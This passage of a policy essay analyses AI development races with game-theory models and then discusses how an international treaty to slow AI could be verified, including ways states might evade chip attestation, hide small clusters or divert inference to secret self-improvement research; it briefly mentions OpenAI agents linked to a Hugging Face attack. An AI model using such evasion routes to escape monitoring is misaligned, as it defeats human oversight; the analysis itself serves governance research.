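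The costly steps companies have taken suggest that a warning can persuade them to give up money or time, but they suggest more strongly that awareness alone is not enough. Most of these steps followed an incident in which a company's own systems misbehaved, while the essays and open letters of the previous three years had produced nothing comparable. Anthropic's delay in pretraining is the main exception, if we accept that no incident prompted it. If companies mostly respond to incidents, safety depends on there being several that are alarming enough to make companies act but mild enough to survive.

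Voluntary, reversible steps can also lead to firmer ones. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 was voluntary and reversible, and within two years the American government had issued guidelines to replace it. But the biologists had stopped the experiments they were worried about while they worked out the rules, whereas AI companies are still doing most of the experiments that worry them.

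## Why rivals who know the danger may still go ahead

A government or company can understand the danger of self-improving AI, wish that nobody would build it, and still have a reason to build it. The economist James Miller argued this in 2012 about both states and investors.

*Elites and AI* quotes Miller's argument about states from his book *Singularity Rising*. In his example, the United States and China can each develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and the slow route is less likely to destroy the world. They might agree to go slowly. But if the United States expects China to keep the agreement, it may go quickly anyway, accepting some extra risk for a much better chance of being first. If it expects China to cheat, it may go quickly to avoid losing. Miller thinks the winner would control everything and could shut down its rivals' AI projects. He adds that the superpowers risked destroying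 the world for less during the Cold War.

He calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma, a problem from game theory. Each side does better by going quickly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both went slowly than if both went quickly.

### Betting on the end of the world

To explain investors' incentives, Miller imagines a racehorse called Recursive Darkness, whose odds are too poor to justify a bet. But the small print says that the world will end if she loses. You should therefore bet everything on her, because if she loses, you couldn't have used the money anyway.

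Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, applied this to companies that try to build AGI. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of multiplying its investors' money by 20 and will otherwise lose it all, so a dollar becomes two on average. Anyone who can turn a dollar into three elsewhere should refuse. The company then adopts a plan with the same chance of success, but now failure would destroy humanity. In every future where money still matters, a dollar invested in the company becomes twenty. The new plan is much worse for the world, but a selfish investor should prefer it. (These numbers are invented.)

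Muehlhauser objected that investors could refuse to fund such a company. In MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013), Miller answers with a story about a mine that probably contains a precious metal but may also contain a monster that would destroy civilisation. Each investor can reason that others will fund the mine anyway, perhaps because they don't believe in monsters, and that somebody else will dig if this company doesn't. A selfish investor cares only about how much his own money raises the chance of disaster, and for most investors that increase is close to zero.

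The economist Robin Hanson accepted Miller's logic but called his assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller had imagined one public company building the whole system in one go and succeeding before anybody else could react. Hanson expected many firms to each improve a small part of the product. He also thought a private firm was more likely than a public one to attempt such a project. Most private firms have a controlling shareholder, who would probably consider futures in which money is worthless. Miller conceded that his analysis was useless to anybody who thought a sudden intelligence explosion was unlikely enough.

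Hanson has been partly right, since several companies now compete and most new models improve only modestly on the last. But his objection is stronger against the argument about the horse than the one about the mine. Betting on the horse makes sense only if failure destroys the value of money, while the argument about the mine requires only a large number of investors who each make little difference. Anthropic fits that description better now that the public can buy its shares. Hanson's reply also doesn't directly address governments. Gradual progress would make being first less valuable, but a government that expects a decisive lead has a reason to hurry even if that expectation is wrong.

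### When danger adds up and when it doesn't

At the FAR.AI event that Conitzer attended, some people described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and others, including Irving, disagreed. Conitzer tested the description with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, but each process that either player starts does expected damage r to both. Expected damage is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. For example, a 1 per cent chance of losing something 150 times as valuable as the benefit gives an r of 3/2.

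Suppose first that the damages add up. The table shows your payoffs, and your rival's are the mirror image.

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You hold back | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the rival does, so a selfish player starts if r is below 1 and holds back if it is above 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 they would get by both holding back if r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only if r is between 1/2 and 1. At 3/4, both players start and each loses 1/2. If r is below 1/2, both gain by going ahead. If r is above 1, a selfish player who understands the danger will hold back without any agreement, so in that case the optimist is right that knowledge is enough.

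But the damages may not add together. Perhaps all such processes are dangerous for the same reason, so that either all end in disaster or none do. A second process then adds no danger, and if both players start one, each gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r.

In this game, if your rival starts, you suffer the damage anyway and gain 1 by starting too. If your rival holds back, you lose more than you gain by starting whenever r is above 1. The game then has two stable outcomes, one where both players start and one where neither does. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

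Conitzer prefers a story about two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if he lived there alone. If one neighbour lights candles, though, a flammable house will burn down whatever the other does, so the other might as well enjoy his own. Conitzer suggests that they could get into this absurd position through habit, if they had always lit tiny candles and then the shops began to sell only huge ones. AI developers likewise got used to pushing ahead when their systems were much weaker.

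### How much suspicion it takes

Conitzer doesn't calculate how suspicious a player must be before it starts, but the answer follows from his table for shared danger. Let p be the probability that your rival will start. Starting gains you 1 if it does and 1 − r if it doesn't, so your expected gain is

p + (1 − p)(1 − r) = 1 − (1 − p)r.

This is positive when p is greater than (r − 1)/r.

| Expected damage r | You start if you think the rival's chance of starting is above |
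|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Stronger belief in the danger therefore helps, because a player must then be more confident that its rival will start before it starts too. But the required probability is always below 1, so a player who is certain that its rival will start always starts too, however bad it expects the result to be.

A warning can also raise p. Suppose a government puts r at 1.5 and its rival's chance of starting at 25 per cent, so it holds back. A briefing then convinces it that the danger is twice as great, which raises the threshold to 67 per cent. But the briefing also describes how powerful the technology would be, and the government now thinks its rival has a 70 per cent chance of starting, so it goes ahead. It would have held back if it had learned only about the danger.

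Suspicion can spread in the same way. Your rival is also judging whether you will rush, so if you seem suspicious, it has a reason to start rushing itself. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that such expectations can be self-fulfilling. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and leading the new world order may not be worth that.

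*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race that is nearly winner-takes-all and finds that more severe shared damage widens the range of conditions under which players rationally deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. Something similar happens in Conitzer's shared-danger game when the rival is certain to start. You gain 1 by starting however large r is, even though your final payoff, 1 − r, falls as r grows. But the players in this game would hold back if they trusted each other enough.

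Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two games, and even a little extra danger from a second process can matter a great deal. If r is 10 and your process would add more than a tenth as much damage as your rival's, you should hold back even if your rival is certain to start. So anyone who takes the danger very seriously can't easily justify a project by saying that others will go ahead anyway. Fear of defeat, however, makes starting more attractive. Without that fear, if the danger is fully shared and r is 10, you would start only if you put the chance of your rival starting above 90 per cent. If you would also lose 5 by letting your rival go ahead alone, that threshold falls to 60 per cent.

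Trust also matters when companies can choose how far to go. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause or slowdown if their competitors joined. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with those remarks and models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the total risk of a disaster that ruins both. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, there is a limit to how far they will go before stopping. With values from one of the paper's examples, competition raises that limit from 1.0 to 3.5 units of development, and doubling the danger lowers it to 1.7.

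Fudenberg and Koh then consider two firms that would each prefer to stop immediately if the other did. They suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive and that each firm suspects the other might never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of strategies that no firm would change on its own) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever.

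### A leader and a laggard

The players in Conitzer's games are evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two countries, one of which may be ahead. Each country either races or pauses. If a country races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing makes a country's AI safe but slows its progress. C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely.

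The table applies their formulas to a fairly predictable race in which the winner takes everything. In the right-hand column, one country is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe C | Evenly matched countries | One country well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
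| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When C rises from 1 to 2, a clear leader pauses, but the laggard then races because it sees a chance to overtake. A moderately effective warning could therefore put the less careful country ahead. A stronger warning stops both, and when one country is well ahead, they do not need to trust each other for this to happen. The leader would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard then has too little to gain by racing.

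Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because concern has grown since 2023. But C is the estimated harm of a catastrophe relative to the estimated value of the prize. Advances that make AI look more dangerous also make it look more valuable, and if both estimates double, C does not change.

### Knowing too much about the competition

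Learning more about a rival can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

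A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that value is above 1.

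When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader lowers its safety just far enough that it isn't worth the runner-up taking even greater risks to win. If the gap is Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to full safety, so a narrow lead is very dangerous.

The table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster.

| Teams, importance of skill μ, enmity e | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
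|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Complete ignorance of capabilities is always safest in this model, and less enmity always helps. In the bottom row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, making all capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own. More teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

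These results concern information about capabilities, so they don't show that warning people about the danger backfires. Every team in the model already knows exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety. A warning would change a team's estimate of that probability, but Armstrong and colleagues hold it fixed. They also exclude enmities below 0 or above 1, so at e = 1 a disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's success, and learning how bad extinction would be can't change anything in the model.

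A single document often contains both kinds of information. METR's report on Anthropic warned governments that AI research was speeding up, but it also gave competitors a better idea of how fast Anthropic was moving.

### The least worried developer

These models mostly assume that rivals agree about the danger, but estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred. In Conitzer's game, when the damages add up, every player who estimates r to be above 1 holds back, so whether anyone starts depends on the lowest estimate.

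Suppose r is really 1.5, and each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly putting it below 1. If there are 3 developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95³, or about 0.86. With 20 developers it falls to 0.36, and with 100 to less than 0.01. The average developer is no worse informed, but there are more chances for somebody to make the mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

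Assuming that developers judge the danger independently overstates the problem, because they read the same reports and tend to be right or wrong together. But people who think AI is fairly safe are probably more willing to start AI companies, so developers as a group may underestimate the danger. A developer can also have a low r without disagreeing about the probability of disaster. For example, a dictator who expects AI to let him rule the world may value the prize more.

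If the danger is shared, a single player who doubts it can make everyone else go ahead. Once the others are certain that he will go ahead, each of them gains by joining in, even if they all put r at 100. Carlsmith points out that a player who doesn't believe in the risk fits neither a Stag Hunt nor a Prisoner's Dilemma. He will rush whatever the others do, and he doesn't want an agreement under which everybody slows down. Reassuring him about his rivals won't help, so somebody has to change his mind or stop him.

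*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If so, restraint by the most careful companies would delay the danger but not remove it. Grace thinks even a year or two of delay could be valuable, because researchers would keep working on safety, and politics and public opinion can change quickly.

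### Is it really a race?

One answer to the problem of the least worried developer is that very few organisations can afford to build frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues use this to justify modelling a game between only two countries, but they assert that computing power and talent are concentrated enough and don't measure it. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow progress considerably, but admits that she has little evidence. Carlsmith notes that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. A government can also bind all the companies in its own country, so that the least worried of them no longer decides. Carlsmith is more optimistic about this than about agreements between countries. But falling costs could still allow more organisations to build frontier AI.

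Another reply is that nobody would gain if AI killed everyone. *Elites and AI* quotes Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, who contrasted this with the atomic bomb, where somebody would have gained if Germany had built it first and taken over the world. She therefore saw a strong incentive to solve the problem together. Her argument works well if disaster is nearly certain, but Miller's rivals race because they hope to be alive and in charge afterwards.

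Grace makes a similar argument with the example of eating sand. People all over the world avoid it without a treaty because hardly anybody wants to do it. If building AI would be bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information might be enough to stop everyone except people who are irrational or have unusual values. Conitzer's game gives the same result when the damages add up and r is above 1.

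She also shows that each player's best choice depends on the payoffs and the chance of doom. In one of her games, a player loses 1 by building AI, everyone loses 10 if doom occurs, and a sole builder who survives takes 10 from the other player. With a 50 per cent chance of doom, each player does best by doing what the other does. From her payoffs we can calculate that building is always better if the chance of doom is below 45 per cent and never better if it is above 90 per cent. But doom in this game is no worse than defeat. If everyone lost 100 from doom instead of 10, building would always be better only below about 8 per cent. A player who thinks extinction is far worse than defeat should therefore be willing to wait at much lower levels of risk, provided the other player waits too.

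The fact that companies are racing doesn't prove racing is good for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The horses might contain treasure or soldiers, and a city would be foolish to pull one in just because its neighbours were.

Even if a rival is certain to race, a player may do better by working on safety, an option that Conitzer's games leave out. In one example from Grace's 2022 essay, unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. If the player puts all its effort into safety, its chance of being first falls from 50 per cent to zero. But half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, and in her model this is worth more than the chance of winning it gives up. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, but she does think they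 are better than the intuition that a player must always race. The result also depends on the rival being able and willing to use the player's safety research.

Others argue that racing defeats its own purpose. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it raises the risk of both a great-power war and losing control of it. They call the situation a trust dilemma, not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and think cooperation is achievable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A country that sped up to protect itself would then face a more dangerous competitor.

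Grace argues that restraint is possible because people have held back nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. People have also neglected valuable technologies without a very good reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year when he made the discovery. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people commonly think.

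Grace's best parallel for a race between countries is the genetic modification of people, which might make a country more competitive. Countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But modified children would take decades to grow up, and no government expects a rival's lead in genetics to let it disarm everyone else. Some governments may well expect a lead in AI to do that. If Hanson is right that AI will advance in many small steps spread across an industry, those governments are probably overestimating what a lead would gain them, and AI is more like the technologies on her list.

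## Whether an agreement to stop or slow down could be checked

A government that would hold back if it trusted its rival needs a way to find out what the rival is doing. In Conitzer's shared-danger game, a country goes ahead only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same, so inspections can prevent a race by keeping that suspicion below the threshold. Inspections must make cheating risky enough that each side believes the other isn't trying it, but they don't have to catch every cheat.

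### What inspectors would look for

Inspectors would want to know who has AI chips, where the data centres are, what the chips are doing and what researchers are working on. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to find out. Chips have serial numbers, and satellites can photograph large data centres. But a photograph doesn't show what a data centre is calculating, and a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads.

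Most proposals start with chips because so few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

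Chips already in use are harder to find. Sales records name the first buyer, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that has become a common unit of computing power.)

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Where new chips went | Smuggled and resold chips | Yes, but nobody collects them all |
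| Satellite images and power data | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Yes |
| Visits to sites | Whether a building holds AI chips | Buildings that nobody suspects | Yes, where the host agrees |
| Meters on power and network cables | Roughly what kind of work is running | Work disguised as something else | Not in mature form |
| Chips that report their own work | Which program ran | Older chips, and chips with altered hardware | Only in weak forms |
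| Rerunning samples of declared work | False declarations | Chips that nobody declared | Not in mature form |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and secret research | Small, loyal teams | Yes, with patchy legal protection |

One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. That takes large transmission lines, which commercial satellites can photograph. A government might hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. But 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, but it is unclear whether anyone could reliably find clusters of 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 are probably quite difficult to find.

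Finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. A crude solution is to connect them with slow cables. Chips have to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a trained one, so a data centre wired this way can run models for customers but can't easily train large ones.

A more exact solution is for each chip to sign a record of the program it ran, using a secret key stored on the chip. Inspectors can check the signature without seeing any private data. But an owner who obtains the key can sign false records. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, note that a state could physically extract the key or use a laser to flip bits inside the chip. A 2024 study cited by Scher and colleagues estimated that developing chips that could resist a competent state would take two to five years. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues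 knew of no significant progress.

Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the work that a data centre declares. If 1 per cent of the declarations are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one false declaration about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works well against an owner who cheats carelessly, but it can't detect work done on undeclared chips.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists one more idea in its August 2026 report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* A trusted AI system would read a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Both sides would have to trust that system, so checking the agreement this way depends on being able to verify the system itself. IFP considers none of the new verification technologies mature, and says that by some optimistic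 counts barely 50 people in the world work on them.

People could reveal violations that monitoring of computer hardware misses. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that frontier development depends on perhaps a few hundred of them. Governments could interview many of these people, notice when they change jobs, and offer asylum to anyone who reports a secret project. A large secret project also needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for years.

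### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a full treaty to show how these methods might fit together. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, where each would have a veto. The treaty's limits depend mainly on how much compute a training run uses. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits as AI changed.

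| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

These limits are strict. They would have forbidden the training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was near the frontier in early 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements.

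A developer planning a run in the middle range would have to show inspectors its code and data, and could use only approved techniques. The technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for things like self-driving cars, medicine and safety evaluations.

Under the proposal, any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move to a monitored facility, and their owners would use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size takes about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit under monitoring. This deadline seems optimistic, because the timetable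 in the proposal's appendix allows up to two years to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

The treaty would also ban research that would help developers make general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across many hidden sites, or make AI chips more efficient. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, employment checks and auditors inside the organisations most likely to break it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the treaty would fail without the ban.

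A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. Both countries would keep spying on each other under the treaty, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but the inspections are supposed to reduce suspicion.

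Members would normally respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could take these measures even against countries that had never signed. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

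Enforcement looks weakest against the countries that matter most. The military precedents in the proposal are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An American attack on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese attack on an American one, could start a nuclear war.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They would accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. They also call their numbers best guesses and say the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

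### Slow projects are easier to catch

Even mediocre monitoring will usually find a hidden project if dangerous AI takes a long time to build. Suppose that monitors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding such a project. The chance that they miss it for six months is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so they would find about 47 per cent of six-month projects. The chance that they miss it for two years is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08, so they would find about 92 per cent of two-year projects.

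A hidden cluster's size determines how long it would take to exceed the treaty's training limit. The times below come from Scher and colleagues, and the 10 per cent figure is invented.

| H100s in the hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance that monitors find it first |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 0.4 per cent |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 per cent |
| 100 | 117 days | 33 per cent |
| 16 | 2 years | 92 per cent |

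Monitors would be much more likely to find a large cluster than a small one, so the same 10 per cent can't be right for all four. The builders also need time to collect and install the chips. If that took a year, monitors with a 10 per cent chance each month would have a 72 per cent chance of finding the cluster before any training began. A cheat therefore has to choose between a large cluster, which trains quickly but is easier to find, and a small one, which is harder to find but has to stay hidden for years.

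The calculation also assumes that every month brings a fresh chance of discovery. A very well-hidden project may be no more likely to have been found after two years than after one. If monitors have a 20 per cent monthly chance of finding half of all projects and no chance of finding the rest, the average chance is still 10 per cent in the first month. But they find only 37 per cent of projects within six months and 50 per cent within two years. Watching for longer would help little after that, so they would need a different method, such as relying on whistleblowers.

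None of this covers a country that cheats openly. If a government expelled the inspectors from a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, though a system able to take over the world would probably need far more computation. Scher and colleagues considered having all AI chips destroyed, which might force a cheating country to spend a decade rebuilding the industry. They decided the chips were too useful to destroy, but mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters.

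### A cap that loosens every year

A fixed limit on compute becomes less strict over time, because developers learn to get more from the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, the same limit would allow about 27 times as much effective training after three years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the original efficiency, which is slightly more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

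To keep the limit on chips equally strict, the technical body would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips, and soon for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The threefold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from about 6 to 150 times as much effective training after three years. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If so, a low cap would loosen more slowly than the average suggests. But AI now speeds up the search for better algorithms. If algorithmic progress were twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective training would grow 729-fold in three years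 instead of 27-fold.

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors watching a smooth trend would get little warning of another such discovery. This is the main argument for restricting research as well as compute. Even an imperfect restriction would be useful, because halving the pace of progress would reduce the factor of 27 to about 5.

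### Why self-improvement is harder to police

The checks described so far work best on a single very large training run, which needs thousands of chips in one place for weeks or months. Recursive self-improvement may not involve such a run. An AI system can help design its successor by writing code, running thousands of small experiments and reading the results. Most of this work is inference, which data centres also run for ordinary customers.

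Suppose, using invented numbers, that a data centre can run 100,000 copies of a model at once, and its owner diverts 2 per cent of them to AI research. That would be equivalent to 2,000 AI researchers working around the clock. A power meter would register no change, and a signed record from the chips would correctly show that they were running an approved model. To catch the owner, inspectors would have to know what the copies were working on. The distinction between training and inference is also less clear than it used to be, because much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to running the model on tasks.

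Developers can improve an AI system without training, by giving a model better instructions or tools or by splitting a task among many copies. A cap on training doesn't limit these improvements, although Scher and colleagues want the technical body to track them.

Scher and colleagues wrote in their proposal that it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new AI system than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. They could mostly set the harder task aside because, as of August 2025, no existing system seemed able to advance AI much simply by running. Once such systems existed, they said, governments would need more invasive measures to control inference as well as training. Their judgement about existing systems was reasonable then, but a year later Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's research by the company's own ratings, so a treaty signed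 now would need those measures from the start.

Faster research would make secret projects harder to catch. If monitors had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a secret project each month, they would catch 92 per cent of projects that lasted two years. If using AI to do the research cut that time to six months, they would catch only 47 per cent. But the experiments would still need compute, so a few people with laptops couldn't run such a project unless somebody found a way to build AI with far less of it.

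### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, think people have become too interested in using special chips to check an agreement. They propose that the US and China send inspectors to work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read the code, messages and records of experiments, question the staff and walk around the data centres, but they couldn't change anything. AI companies already record most of this for their own use, so giving inspectors access might require little more than giving them passwords.

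Inspections would work better against self-improvement than a power meter would, because inspectors could see what the AI systems were doing. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors look first at whatever is using the most compute. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, monitor how much compute a company uses to run its own models internally, and prevent AI systems from starting training runs.

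Inspectors with access to the records could still miss what is in them. OpenAI had complete access to its own systems, but it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had publicly disclosed it. Foreign inspectors would know less about the systems than OpenAI did. Choussat and Khoja propose letting inspectors use AI agents to search the records. This would help with the volume, but the inspectors would need agents they can trust.

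Inspectors would also miss a secret project if a government ran it at a site they didn't know about. To find such projects, Choussat and Khoja propose counting chips. Inspectors would compare manufacturers' production and sales with the chips in declared data centres, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest. But if a factory sold 5 million chips and inspectors could account for 4.9 million, the missing 2 per cent would be 100,000 chips, which could be the result of breakage and bad bookkeeping or could be running one of the largest AI projects in the world.

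### Preparing to slow down

Choussat and Khoja believe that an international slowdown needs only political will. IFP agrees that governments could make a reliable deal today if they accepted large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, but it doubts that they should have to. It warns that with current methods, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because inspectors can more easily confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only harmless work. Better technology would let governments forbid a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone.

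IFP was responding to the July letter on pacing, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed. IFP found some evidence that companies are getting close to automating AI research, but considered the risks of this harder to measure. It therefore recommends preparing to slow down without deciding to. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into safety research or into getting existing AI to more users. IFP thinks AI could still advance much faster than it does today.

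Most of its 23 recommendations would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. For verification, it recommends that American companies and the government form a consortium, build test data centres and hold a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. It also recommends that the United States use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, supports the proposals and compares AI development to a car with an accelerator and no brake. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops frontier AI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic has separately said the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development.

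IFP also recommends tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, to lengthen the American lead and leave more time to manage the risks. This is hard to reconcile with asking China to cooperate, because the Chinese government may conclude that the United States wants to win the race first and slow down afterwards. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty, which might make the offer more credible to the Chinese government but reduce support for it in Washington.

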